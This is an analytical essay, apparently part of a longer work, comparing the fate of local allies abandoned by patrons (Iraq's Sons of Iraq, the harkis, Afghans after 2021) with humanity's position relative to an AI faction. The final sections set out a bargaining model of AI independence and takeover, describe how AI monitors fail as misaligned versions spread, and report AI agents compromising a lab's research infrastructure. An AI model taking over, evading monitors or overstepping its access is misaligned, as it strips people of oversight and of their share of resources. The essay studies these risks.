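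Events in Anbar, the Iraqi province that Clayton and Thomson examine in detail, suggest that insurgent violence was both a cause and a result of local Sunni tribes changing sides. The tribes began to break with the insurgents in 2005, partly because the insurgents were killing their people. Insurgent attacks that killed civilians increased as the tribes changed sides, and peaked in September 2006, the month the tribes formed a council to fight al-Qaeda in Iraq.

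### What the Sons of Iraq supplied

The tribal revolt became known as the Awakening. In June 2007 the American military began paying members of the revolt, along with recruits elsewhere, to guard checkpoints, buildings and neighbourhoods, and eventually called them the Sons of Iraq. Many were former insurgents. They earned about $300 a month, and by mid-2008 there were nearly 100,000 of them in nine provinces. SIGIR's *Sons of Iraq Program* (2011), an audit by the American inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, put the programme's cost at about $370 million.

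The militias' most valuable service was providing information. In June 2007, militia members in Diyala province told American troops where to find 261 roadside bombs. In Anbar, the troops found 1,222 weapons caches in 2006 and 2,111 in the first nine months of 2007. American-led forces killed an average of 32 civilians a month there before the tribes formed their council, and 4 a month in the second half of 2007.

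Some of that improvement may have come from the "surge", in which the United States sent about 30,000 more troops to Iraq in 2007 and moved soldiers from large bases into neighbourhoods. SIGIR could not separate the effect of the surge from that of the guard programme. Its auditors examined 98 project files and found evidence in only one that anyone had checked whether the guards did their work. Commanders were convinced that the programme had helped, but nobody had collected the data to show how much.

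### Who attacked them

In the year after the tribes formed their council, insurgents killed 637 civilians in Anbar in 195 attacks, making it the deadliest year of the war for civilians there. A bomb killed the movement's leader, Sheikh Sattar Albu Risha, in 2007.

The tribes needed American protection to survive such attacks. In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro used interviews with 70 officers to trace four earlier attempts by Sunni groups to change sides. All four failed, at least three because the groups could not withstand al-Qaeda's counterattacks. In late 2005, for example, 17 tribal elders founded the Anbar People's Council and sent their men to join the police. In January 2006 al-Qaeda bombed a police recruitment drive, killing 70 people. By the end of the month it had killed almost half the founders, and the council disbanded.

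The Americans had welcomed the council's recruits but did not protect its leaders. At the time, most American troops lived on large fortified bases and patrolled in vehicles, so they were slow to help and could do little to stop assassins. The Awakening began in a district where an American commander was already using the methods that the surge later spread across Iraq. Its members offered the Americans no more help than the earlier groups had, but they had guards nearby.

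Even so, the work was dangerous. SIGIR reports that at the peak, in the spring of 2008, about 100 attacks a month killed about 75 members. Whiteside (2016), in *The Islamic State and the Return of Revolutionary Warfare*, found 677 deaths that year in press and morgue records. Among roughly 90,000 members, that is about 7.5 per 1,000, nearly twice the American military's rate in Iraq. The true rate was probably higher, since such records miss some deaths.

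### After the handover

The Iraqi government took over the programme between October 2008 and April 2009. It had promised jobs to 95,120 members but had offered them to only 39,224 by the end of 2010, with no offers since November 2009. It paid the remaining members on time in only 42 percent of cases. Some of the jobs offered were as janitors, which former fighters considered beneath them.

The insurgents, who now called themselves the Islamic State of Iraq, had begun a "Campaign against the Traitors". They killed some members of the Awakening and tried to win others back. In Baqubah, the capital of Diyala, a jailed insurgent telephoned his cousin, a local Awakening commander, and advised him to rejoin the insurgency. The commander refused, but others accepted such offers. The government sometimes arrested Awakening members on suspicion of working with the insurgents.

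Whiteside argues that the Islamic State did most of the killing of Awakening members. In many other accounts, the government caused the movement's collapse by neglecting the Sunni fighters or letting Shia militias kill them. In the farming district of Jurf ah Sakhr, the Islamic State claimed 46 Awakening deaths between 2007 and 2013 in its own reports, while press and morgue records show 55. In the town of Garma the totals are also close, at 46 and 44, but this seems to be a coincidence, because the group claimed 25 deaths there in 2008, when the records show 4, and 11 in 2013, when the records show 31. In Baqubah it claimed about half of the 312 recorded deaths, although 32 months of its reports are missing.

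Nationally, recorded deaths did not surge as soon as the Americans handed over control. They fell from 677 in 2008 to 254 in 2009 and stayed between 200 and 262 a year until 2012. They then rose to 546 in 2013, as the insurgents regained territory. By early 2014 the insurgents had taken Garma and much of Anbar. Whiteside's explanation fits the charge of neglect, since a government that distrusted these men and paid them late had little reason to guard them.

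The insurgents also wanted to discourage future rivals. *Nine Bullets for the Traitors, One for the Enemy* (Whiteside 2018) describes a decade of propaganda meant to turn the Arabic word for "Awakening" into a term of abuse for any Sunni group that opposed them.

### Militias that villagers start themselves

In 2013, young people in the Nigerian city of Maiduguri formed the Civilian Joint Task Force to fight the Islamist insurgents of Boko Haram. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Dying to Save* reports that their knowledge of the area helped soldiers tell insurgents from civilians, so the army harmed fewer civilians. That November, Human Rights Watch warned that Boko Haram had responded by attacking both the task force and the neighbourhoods it came from (quoted in ADF's *Security Professionals Weigh the Risks and Rewards*, 2015). Agbiboa, who studied the same force, also found both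 effects and adds that such groups can turn on the people they were meant to protect.

In field research in north-eastern Nigeria, Buba and colleagues found that militias protected people from Boko Haram where communities had strong local leaders and close social ties. These communities formed their own militias and kept control of them. Where communities lacked such leaders and ties, the army often imposed a militia, which residents struggled to control and which did little to stop the rebels.

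This comparison has its own selection problem. A community with trusted leaders might also be better at hiding people, spreading warnings or negotiating with insurgents, so it might have been safer even without a militia. Buba and colleagues note that the same strengths help communities to stay neutral or resist without violence.

Jentzsch (2023), in *Civilian violent mobilization and the intensity of civil war in Mozambique*, found that even a militia with local roots may protect people only for a while. By 1988 the war between Mozambique's government and the Renamo rebels had reached a stalemate in which neither side protected the population. A traditional healer, Manuel António, then built up a militia, Naparama, whose members fought with spears and knives and believed a potion made them immune to bullets. It grew from about 400 members in July 1990 to several thousand.

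In Lugela district, Naparama began in a camp for displaced people, where António asked the local administration for permission to recruit. Its 240 men helped people return home and brought back civilians whom Renamo had abducted. Jentzsch attributes this success to trust between the militia, local officials and the army, which kept Naparama from preying on villagers as other armed groups did. Elsewhere, Naparama members looted and killed civilians they suspected of helping Renamo.

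Trust between Naparama and the government did not prevent rebel retaliation. Renamo made Naparama its main target, formed a counter-militia, and probably killed António in December 1991. Government and newspaper records show less violence in Zambézia province in 1991 and more in 1992. The increase had other possible causes, since Renamo was also trying to seize districts before the October 1992 ceasefire. Jentzsch also warns that her records are fullest for the most violent year.

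Both studies suggest that militias protect people better when villagers start and control them, probably because these militias put the village's safety ahead of the army's needs. The Anbar People's Council met that condition. Tribal elders founded it, and it had wider popular support than the tribe that later led the Awakening, but al-Qaeda still destroyed it within weeks.

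## What happens when the patron leaves: Algeria in 1962 and Afghanistan since 2021

Al-Qaeda destroyed the Anbar People's Council while the Americans still wanted its recruits, but other client populations have faced their worst danger after their patron no longer wanted their help. *Abandonment* is a patron's withdrawal of protection from the people who served it, once they are no longer useful or the war is lost. France abandoned most of its Algerian auxiliaries in 1962. When the United States and its allies withdrew from Afghanistan in August 2021, they left behind many of the Afghans who had worked and fought alongside them.

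### A promise that gets harder to keep

A patron at war has good reason to promise its workers protection, and to keep that promise for as long as it needs them. When the war ends, it no longer benefits from their service. Protecting them also becomes harder, because it means either keeping soldiers in a country the patron wants to leave or moving whole families to its own. The workers remain in danger, since they cannot undo their service and a rival's grudge can outlast their usefulness. This is a *commitment problem*, in which everyone can see in advance that the patron will have to honour its promise after it has become harder to keep.

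An invented example shows what the promise is worth to a recruit. Suppose that a villager who stays out of the war has a 5 percent chance of dying in it and is safe afterwards. Joining the patron's auxiliaries cuts the wartime risk to 2 percent. After the war, an auxiliary whom the patron takes out of the country is safe, but one it leaves behind has a 20 percent chance of dying in reprisals. If the chance of being left behind is p, joining is safer only if

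0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20 × p < 0.05

This is true only when p is below about 15 percent. But if violence on the villager's own side of the valley makes the risk of staying out 25 percent, joining is safer even for someone who is certain the patron will leave them behind.

A patron could make its promise more believable by delivering early, for example by letting recruits and their families settle in its own country during the war. But those who can leave may do so, and the patron would lose their services. If it waits, the promise depends on its conscience, pressure from its own soldiers and voters, or its wish to recruit local allies in a later war.

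### Who the harkis were and why they joined

France had ruled Algeria for more than a century when the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its war for independence in November 1954. The historian Abderahmen Moumen estimates in *The harkis, from Algeria to France* (Chemins de mémoire) that the French army recruited 200,000 to 250,000 Algerian auxiliaries during the war. The harkis were one of five kinds of auxiliary. The army hired them near their homes, first by the day and then by the month, to patrol, scout, guard and inform.

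People later used the word "harki" for every Algerian who had sided with France. The day after the ceasefire of 19 March 1962, Le Monde counted 263,000 Algerians in French service, out of a population of nine million (Evans 2016, *Reprisal Violence and the Harkis in French Algeria, 1962*). Only 58,000 were harkis in the strict sense. The others were 60,000 people in villages organised for self-defence, 60,000 soldiers, 50,000 civil servants, 20,000 men attached to the army's rural administration offices and 15,000 police.

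Some recruits thought of themselves as French. The landowner Bachaga Boualam, who became vice-president of the French National Assembly, persuaded much of his tribe, the Beni Boudouane, to take France's side. Many more needed the pay, especially after the French moved two million people into camps. A 29-year-old man with three small children joined the local police in 1956, in a region where the FLN was weak. The French immediately posted him to Kabylia, where the FLN was strong, and he gradually realised that he was fighting a war.

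Others joined to stay alive. Service could protect a man from abuse by the French army and from the FLN, which killed villagers it suspected of disloyalty. One harki remembered people waking to find that a neighbour's throat had been cut in the night, and concluding that their own turn might come for no reason. Mohammed Harbi, a historian who had been an FLN activist, thinks this violence partly explains why harki numbers rose sharply in 1957. For these recruits, as for the villager in the violent part of the valley, joining was safer whatever happened later.

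Once someone had served, leaving could be more dangerous than staying. French officers threatened to torture the father of Saïd Ferdi, a 13-year-old prisoner, unless the boy worked for them. After that he had to keep fighting, because the FLN would execute him as a traitor if it caught him. Many recruits kept a way out by helping both sides, and the historian Michel Roux calculates that about 40 percent gave the FLN some help.

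The FLN used the commitment problem in its propaganda. In November 1958 Colonel Amirouche, an FLN commander, wrote to a harki leader that France "will well and truly abandon you." He added that people would always hate the man's children as the sons of a traitor.

### From the ceasefire to the killings

In 1959 General Maurice Challe, the French commander in Algeria, raised new harki units for an offensive that reduced the FLN's forces inside the country to a small remnant. The harkis had joined on the understanding that France would never hand Algeria to the FLN. But President Charles de Gaulle wanted the offensive to strengthen his position for a settlement, and after huge nationalist demonstrations in December 1960 he decided to negotiate. Shame at breaking their promises to the harkis helped draw some officers, including Challe, into a failed coup in April 1961.

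The peace agreement banned reprisals, as the FLN's provisional government had accepted in secret talks the previous November, but no clause dealt specifically with Algerians who had served France. In effect, France replaced its own protection with a promise from its enemy. That promise also had a commitment problem, because the FLN had reason to promise forgiveness while its former opponents were still armed and less reason to keep the promise once they had disarmed. François-Xavier Hautreux, in Chemins de mémoire's *The harkis' Algerian War*, puts the number of harkis still armed in March 1962 at 40,000.

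In the weeks after the ceasefire, the FLN promised in some statements that nobody would harm the harkis. A directive of 10 April told members to use tact, win the harkis over for the time being, and keep a blacklist for final judgement after independence. Even leaders who meant to forgive could not control everyone below them. One local FLN leader told a meeting of the Beni Boudouane that the new state would pardon them, but that he would kill them all if it were up to him. A harki at the meeting began preparing to leave for France.

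The French army discharged most auxiliaries, took their weapons and sent them home as future citizens of Algeria. Four ministers issued orders limiting how many could move to France. They cited the need to control migration, the difficulty of integrating the newcomers, and fear that some would help the OAS, a terrorist organisation of French settlers. On 3 April de Gaulle told his ministers that the harkis were "a magma which had served no purpose" and that France should get rid of them without delay.

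Killings were mostly isolated until independence on 5 July because, Evans argues, the French army's presence still deterred massacres. In Kabylia, the massacres began in earnest at the end of July. French troops were still in the country, but Paris had ordered them not to intervene, so the harkis lost their protection before the army left. From August, troops could not go out to look for threatened harkis and had to screen those who reached a barracks. Some killers staged massacres near French barracks to show that Algeria was now sovereign.

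Improvised popular tribunals organised much of the first wave of violence. Crowds beat prisoners, spat on them and made them do degrading tasks, sometimes for days, before killing them. In one town, killers dragged three former auxiliaries behind a lorry until they died. Attackers more often raped women or shaved their heads than killed them. Some harkis who had changed sides shortly before independence took a leading part in the violence to prove their loyalty.

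The killings eased in September, when Ahmed Ben Bella won the struggle for power within the FLN. They resumed around 1 November, the anniversary of the start of the war, and this time the new state's army and police did more to direct them. They gradually stopped in early 1963. The authorities also put thousands of prisoners to work clearing the mined barriers that the French had built along the Moroccan and Tunisian borders. The new state needed the mines removed but had little reason to care whether the prisoners survived. Many stayed in prison until 1965, when the government released 20,000.

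### How many died

Estimates of the dead range from 10,000 to 150,000. The last column of the table gives each estimate as a share of the 263,000 people Le Monde counted.

| Estimate | Whose | Basis | Deaths per 1,000 in French service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Jean Lacouture, Le Monde | Press report covering 19 March to 1 November 1962 | 38 |
| 10,000–25,000 | Benjamin Stora | Historian's estimate | 38–95 |
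| 30,000 | Gilbert Meynier | Historian's estimate | 114 |
| 72,000–144,000 | Harki organisations | One district's toll multiplied by 72 | 274–548 |
| 150,000 | Mohand Hamoumou | Historian's estimate | 570 |

These rates are rough because some victims had left French service before the ceasefire or were relatives of people who had served, and some of the 263,000 reached France.

The high figures from harki organisations rest on a report by Jean-Marie Robert, a French civil servant in Kabylia, who put the dead in his district at 1,000 to 2,000. The organisations multiplied his estimate by the 72 such districts in Algeria. That would be reasonable only if his district was typical, but the violence was very uneven. A toll of 150,000 would also exceed the 141,000 Algerians whom, by the figure Evans uses, French forces killed in eight years of war. The lowest figure, Lacouture's, leaves out the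 second wave of killings because the period it covers ends just as that wave began. The French army's reports are little help, since the army had few troops in the remote areas where much of the killing took place and the FLN concealed the killings.

Evans adds that harki groups in France used the numbers in their political campaigns. Moumen thinks nobody can give a precise figure. A toll in the low tens of thousands fits the evidence best, though it is far from certain.

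Even 10,000 is more than three times the number of harkis who died on missions during the war, which Hautreux puts at about 3,000.

### Afghanistan's amnesty and the UN's counts

On 15 August 2021, the day the Taliban took Kabul, their spokesman announced a pardon for everyone who had worked for the fallen government. Taliban leaders have often repeated this, but by mid-2023 they had published no text defining whom the amnesty covered. By then the new authorities had killed at least 218 former officials and members of the security forces, according to *A barrier to securing peace* (2023), a report from the United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA). In most cases they detained the victims first, often briefly.

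Almost half of these killings took place in the first four and a half months, according to *Records of extrajudicial killings and other abuse*, a summary by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA). The mission recorded another 70 in 2022 (KabulNow, 2023).

| Period | Killings recorded by UNAMA | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August to December 2021 | Just under half of 218 | More than 20 |
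| 2022 | 70 | 6 |
| January to June 2023 | Forty-odd | 7 |
| January to September 2025 | 27 | 3 |
| October to December 2025 | 14 | 5 |
| January to September 2026 | 17 | 2 |

The figure for late 2025 comes from Atlas Press's *UNAMA Reports Killing of 14 Former Government Forces*. The 2026 total is the sum of three quarterly counts: five killings in KabulNow's *At Least 5 Former Security Personnel Killed in Afghanistan in Three Months*, eight in UNAMA's *Update on the human rights situation in Afghanistan* (2026), and four in Afghan Paper's *قتل و بازداشت نظامیان پیشین همچنان ادامه دارد* (2026). All of these counts are minimums.

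The counts are not strictly comparable. The 218 include only killings that credible reports attributed to the authorities, while the cases in the 2026 updates include shootings by unidentified gunmen. If the updates followed the earlier rule, the decline might look steeper.

Other monitors have counted more cases than the UN. The New York Times documented 490 former officials and soldiers whom the Taliban had killed or made to disappear in the first six months of Taliban rule. Rawadari, an Afghan human rights organisation, recorded 55 killings in the first half of 2023, 51 in the first half of 2024 and 20 in the first half of 2025, but warned that the fall might reflect how hard it had become to get information. KabulNow's *Former Afghan Army Commander Says 184 Killings of Ex-Security Personnel Documented* reports that Sami Sadat, a former army commander who now leads an opposition movement,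 claimed in 2026 to have documented more than 184 killings in three months, many times the UN's figure for any recent quarter. Sadat has a political interest in a high number, but some deaths may also go unreported because families fear the Taliban.

Killings also fall when fewer potential victims are within reach. Professor de Jong, whom the EUAA interviewed for *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces*, warns against judging the danger by recorded killings, because many interpreters have left the country and others live in hiding, apart from their families.

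Even so, undercounting alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference from Algeria. The lowest estimate for Algeria is 10,000 deaths in under eight months, about twenty times the New York Times figure for the first six months in Afghanistan. Evacuation explains some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the Taliban quickly controlled the whole country, while FLN factions spent the summer of 1962 fighting each other and local groups acted unchecked. The lull after Ben Bella's victory fits this explanation, but the killings that November do not, because by then a government was in charge and its own forces were carrying them out.

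### Records that outlast the service

A former employee can hide a badge in a shoe, as interpreters in Baghdad did, but cannot destroy records that other people hold. Ten days after the takeover, Taliban fighters pulled a former police officer out of a car bound for Kabul and searched his phone. He told them he was a student, but they found photographs of him with interior ministry officials. Local people found his body three days later.

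People can also reveal one another. A joint media investigation found that the Taliban had tortured three former special forces soldiers to get contact details for their colleagues.

A patron's lists may be the most dangerous records, because they cover so many people at once. In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence leaked the names of more than 18,000 Afghans who had worked for British forces, along with some of their relatives. Refugee Legal Support, a charity, published research in October 2025 on 350 Afghans affected by the leak. Twenty-one said it had led to the killing of relatives still in Afghanistan, and 28 said it had led to the killing of former colleagues. Respondents also reported 210 house searches and 99 direct death threats. A caseworker who had raised the alarm about the leak compiled a list of 200 people allegedly killed after it.

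In July 2025 the British defence secretary had no information that the leak had led to any deaths. Both accounts may be honest. Relatives can know that someone was killed without knowing how the killers found them, and the Taliban had other ways of identifying people, as the police officer's death shows. People who seek help from a legal charity may also have suffered more than others on the list. Still, the house searches suggest that the authorities were looking for many of these people.

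Britain needed such records, because a patron that means to bring its workers to safety has to know who they are and check that they served. Better records make that promise easier to keep, but they are also more useful to the patron's rival if the patron loses them.

### Killed for serving, for fighting, or for what they had done

Some people who die after a war die because they fought or committed crimes, not because they were useful to the losing side. Under international law, the authorities in power after a civil war should grant the widest possible amnesty for taking part, except to people suspected of war crimes, whom states should investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute.

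The killers in Algeria did not distinguish between people who had committed abuses and people who had only served France. Some harki units had a reputation for abuses, and Evans thinks that this increased the desire for revenge. But the new state never held major trials, as France did for its own collaborators after 1944, so nobody established which men had tortured prisoners and which had stood guard for a few weeks. Most of the victims were poor, largely illiterate peasants, while the leading figures, who bore more responsibility, mostly escaped to France. A minority of the victims were administrators and local politicians whose offence was to have benefited from French reforms, and having served France seems to have been reason enough to kill them.

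The FLN treated the harkis as a threat even after France had stopped employing them, partly because it feared that France would use them to keep influence over the new state. People can therefore be in danger because a rival expects them to be useful to their old patron again.

By mid-2023, the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) had documented at least 800 human rights violations against former officials and security personnel, including killings, arrests, torture and threats. About 28 percent were against people in civilian posts, from district officials to judges, so people who had not fought were also in danger of arrest or worse. Soldiers, police and intelligence officers were killed most often, which suggests that fighting and intelligence work carried a higher risk of death than other government service. The comparison is only partial because UNAMA did not relate its figures to the number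 of people in each job.

De Jong's account also bears on whether cleaners were in as much danger as interpreters, which the Iraqi evidence left open. De Jong considers interpreters prime targets, and thinks that risk depended partly on how sensitive a person's work was, with security, intelligence and combat work more dangerous than development projects. But cleaners, drivers and guards often came from the places where the foreign forces operated, so their neighbours knew exactly what they had done. Interpreters from elsewhere could sometimes go home to a district where nobody had seen them at work. Less useful workers may therefore be easier to find, though less attractive as targets.

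On 18 July 2026 gunmen in the eastern province of Khost shot dead a former member of the Khost Protection Force, which had worked closely with the American Central Intelligence Agency. He had returned from the United States ten days earlier. Pajhwok Afghan News' *Former Afghan special forces member killed after return from US* (2026) reports that the police blamed a personal feud and rejected claims of a political motive. The Taliban often explain such deaths this way, and sometimes they may be right. Even then, the victim's past can matter, because a man whose patron has left and whose new rulers regard him as a traitor has nobody to protect him from his enemies.

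### Who got out

Moving people beyond the reach of those who want to kill them is the surest way to protect them after a war, and also the most expensive. After the leak, Britain secretly resettled 4,500 former Afghan allies whom it believed to be at risk, a number equal to about a quarter of the names on the list. Other Afghans on the list remained in hiding. Those resettled were no longer useful to the British army, but officials knew that a British mistake had increased the danger, and Britain would have found it hard to blame anyone else for any deaths.

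France sheltered thousands of threatened people in its army camps in Algeria between March and July 1962, and in late June, days before independence, it took about 10,000 of them to France. By the end of 1963 the army had moved 27,000. The government authorised nearly 25,000 former auxiliaries to settle in France, about a tenth of the total according to Moumen. In the invented example, joining was safer only if the chance of being left behind was below 15 percent, but under the official plan that chance was about 90 percent.

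Far more people escaped than the plan allowed. By December 1964 nearly 42,000 people had passed through the French camps for harki families, and more than 40,000 others had reached France without going through them. Some made their own way, and others had help from French officers who disobeyed orders because they thought leaving their men behind was dishonourable. These officers had made the promises in person and knew the people who had relied on them, while the ministers in Paris had to manage migration and relations with the new Algerian government.

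Usefulness had little to do with whom the government welcomed. About a million settlers left Algeria in the same period, and the French public resented many of them but regarded them as French. Neither the public nor de Gaulle saw the harkis that way, despite their years of service. De Gaulle would accept individuals such as Boualam, whom he considered assimilated, but he told his cabinet on 25 July that Muslims fleeing Algeria were refugees and could not count as people returning home. An order four days earlier had stripped them of French nationality, which they could regain only by applying to a judge.

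Harkis who reached France were also treated unfairly. Families lived in tents and then in huts, some for a few days and some for years. The authorities sent thousands whom they considered unable to integrate to two disciplinary camps, and settled others in 69 isolated logging villages. Protests at the camps in 1975 forced the government to act. In 2016, 54 years after Algerian independence, President François Hollande acknowledged "the responsibility of French governments in abandoning the harkis", which Dawn (2016) describes as the first official recognition of the state's role.

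Exile protects people only while the host country lets them stay. In the first three months of 2026, UNAMA documented at least eight abuses of former military personnel who had come back to Afghanistan from neighbouring countries. One victim, a former militia commander, had fled to Iran and been forced to return. Gunmen shot him dead at home about five months later. On 10 April, Iranian authorities sent a former army officer back to the Afghan city of Herat. He went missing the same day, and his family had still not heard from him when UNAMA reported the case in July.

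## What AI systems still need people for, and what that dependence buys

France and the United States stopped needing their local allies when they gave up their wars, whereas an AI faction could stop needing people once machines can do the same work. The *dependence period* is the time before then, when the faction still needs human labour to keep running and growing.

No AI system is a patron yet, because companies hire the people who keep AI running. But an AI faction would need someone to do the same jobs.

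### What people still do

AI runs on chips in data centres. People make the chips, put up the buildings, connect them to the power grid and replace the parts that fail. Some of this work can't keep up with demand. Delays in grid connections hold back new data centres, and so do shortages of chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished unit. A model that gets better at writing code still can't do this physical work without machines.

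AI research needs people less than it did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs. By Anthropic's own figures, reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a September 2026 Reuters story on KSL, its AI model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March. AI worked with people on more than 90 percent of it, and Claude did not work fully autonomously on any part.

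OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar change at a rival company. Until June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also had to step in to correct the agents at least once in more than half of the successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

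Judgement may not remain a human speciality for long. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the speed-up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can check little of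 this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that a trend only a few months old will continue.

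As AI takes over most tasks, the remaining people can become more useful. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the bottlenecks. If AI can do nine of the ten steps in a project, the person who does the tenth can hold up all of it.

### Mohseni's model of people and AI sharing resources

Usefulness alone does not determine how well off workers are, as the helots of Sparta showed. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when an AI would leave people better off than they were before AI existed. He uses the biological term *mutualism* for a relationship that benefits both sides.

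His model has two parties, humanity and AI, which bargain over one unit of resources.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The share of resources that people get. The AI keeps 1 − x. |
| κ | Capability: what the AI produces towards its goal from each unit of resources |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people's help |
| γ | The cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output |
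| α | Alignment: how much weight the AI gives to people's welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (all) |

Mohseni measures how well off people are by

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI raises s, so they can reach the same payoff with less. The share they need, x_h, is 1/s. If AI makes resources three times as productive for people, they need a third of them.

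Suppose that the AI does not care about people at all (α = 0). If it reaches a deal and gives people enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x). If bargaining fails, it produces κθ on its own and loses κγ to whatever damage people can do. So it accepts a deal only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ − κγ

Capability cancels out, and the AI will leave people any share below 1 − θ + γ. People can therefore be better off than before AI only if

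x_h < (1 − θ) + γ

The first term on the right is the AI's dependence on people, and the second is the harm people can do to it. Together, these two kinds of *leverage* must exceed the share that people need.

### A numerical example

Suppose the AI produces 100 with people's help (κ = 100) and people need a third of the resources (s = 3). If the AI could keep half its productivity without them (θ = 0.5), it would produce 50 alone. A deal that gave people 40 percent would leave it with 60, so both sides could gain. If θ rises to 0.8, the AI would produce 80 alone. Giving people the third they need would leave it with 67, so it would refuse.

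| Independence, θ | Cost people can impose, γ | The AI accepts shares below | People's payoff at that limit (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No deal |

When θ is 0.8, people can still do well if they can destroy a fifth of the AI's output, because a failed deal would then leave it with 60 instead of 80. But the AI would be better off if people did not exist, so the relationship is a truce rather than mutualism.

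That kind of leverage also shrinks as the AI becomes more capable. If people can destroy 20 units of output, that is a fifth of what an AI with κ = 100 can produce, but only a fiftieth if κ is 1,000. In the second case, with θ still at 0.8, the AI would leave people no more than 22 percent. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, limits his analysis to AI of roughly human-level power for a similar reason, since conflict harms the stronger side less as its advantage grows.

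People can still restrict AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, brought it back with tighter restrictions, and paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted its most capable class of models, and the computing power devoted to that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of that lost computing power. The company could easily restrict a particular model, but most of the computing was still used for AI research.

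### Why needing people does not mean paying them well

Even if a deal could benefit both sides, the AI may not have to offer it. Mohseni gives each side some bargaining power, which reflects advantages such as patience and speed. People also lose a fraction δ of their former payoff if bargaining fails, because the AI may fight them or outbid them for land and energy. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power offers people only slightly more than they would get without a deal, or enough to keep them working, whichever is greater.

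Suppose people would lose half of what they had before AI if the talks failed. They would then accept a payoff of about 0.32, which requires less than 13 percent of the resources when s is 3. The AI can hold them to this payoff even if it could produce nothing without them, and the helots were in much the same position.

Mohseni traces a path on which the AI's independence, capability and bargaining power all rise together. Trade alone stops keeping people above their old level when θ is only about 0.34, a point at which the AI would still lose about two thirds of its productivity without them. He also tested 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62 percent of them, but an AI that did not care about people agreed to one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not forecasts.

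### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once an AI needs nobody and nobody can hurt it, anything it leaves to people is a cost to its own goal. It then has to be *aligned*, or to care about them enough to pay this cost. Mohseni shows that α must exceed

κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

When people need a third of the resources, the required alignment is 0.84 if κ is 10, 0.98 if κ is 100 and 0.998 if κ is 1,000. These numbers depend on the units for each side's payoff. But the requirement approaches perfect alignment as capability grows if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that it always finds further resources more valuable relative to what people could do with them.

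This assumption may be false, because AI may also make people much more productive, so that they need a smaller share. If s always equalled κ, an AI with all the bargaining power would need an α of only about 0.73, however capable it became. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only so far.

Alignment also has to survive competition between versions of an AI. Suppose that aligned versions leave a third of their resources to people, while misaligned ones, whose goals differ from what people want, leave nothing and grow faster. If monitors catch a misaligned version half the time and take half its resources, its expected loss is a quarter. That is less than the third it saves, so misaligned versions spread. If monitors caught them 80 percent of the time, the expected loss would be 40 percent, enough to stop the spread. But if the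 monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned versions become more common. If the detection rate starts at 80 percent, misaligned versions take over once they make up more than a sixth of the population.

### Replaceable workers have no leverage

The analysis so far has assumed that humanity bargains as one party, but real workers compete with one another. Suppose an AI needs electricians to keep its data centres running, and two towns each have enough electricians to do all the work. The electricians of each town had a payoff of 0.63 before AI and would have 0.4 if they sold it nothing. If one town asks for 0.6, the other can offer to do the work for 0.59, and they keep undercutting each other down to 0.4. Mohseni proves that identical suppliers always end up with only what they would have had without a deal, however much the AI depends on the work.

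Workers keep their leverage if they act together, or if the AI cannot get what they provide anywhere else. Few of the people who keep AI running meet either condition. Builders, electricians and the technicians who swap failed parts have skills that many others have or could learn. The only company able to make an essential machine would have a lot of leverage, but its employees would share in it only if they were hard to replace. A union or government that controlled every supplier of some necessity could also hold out for a better deal. Researchers who decide whether to train or release a model have that leverage only while they hold the job.

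The proof assumes that each group can supply everything the AI needs, which is not true in a shortage. If two towns together have too few electricians, the AI has to hire from both, and neither has to undercut the other. Current shortages in grid connections and chip packaging may therefore give some suppliers leverage until there are more trained workers or more factories.

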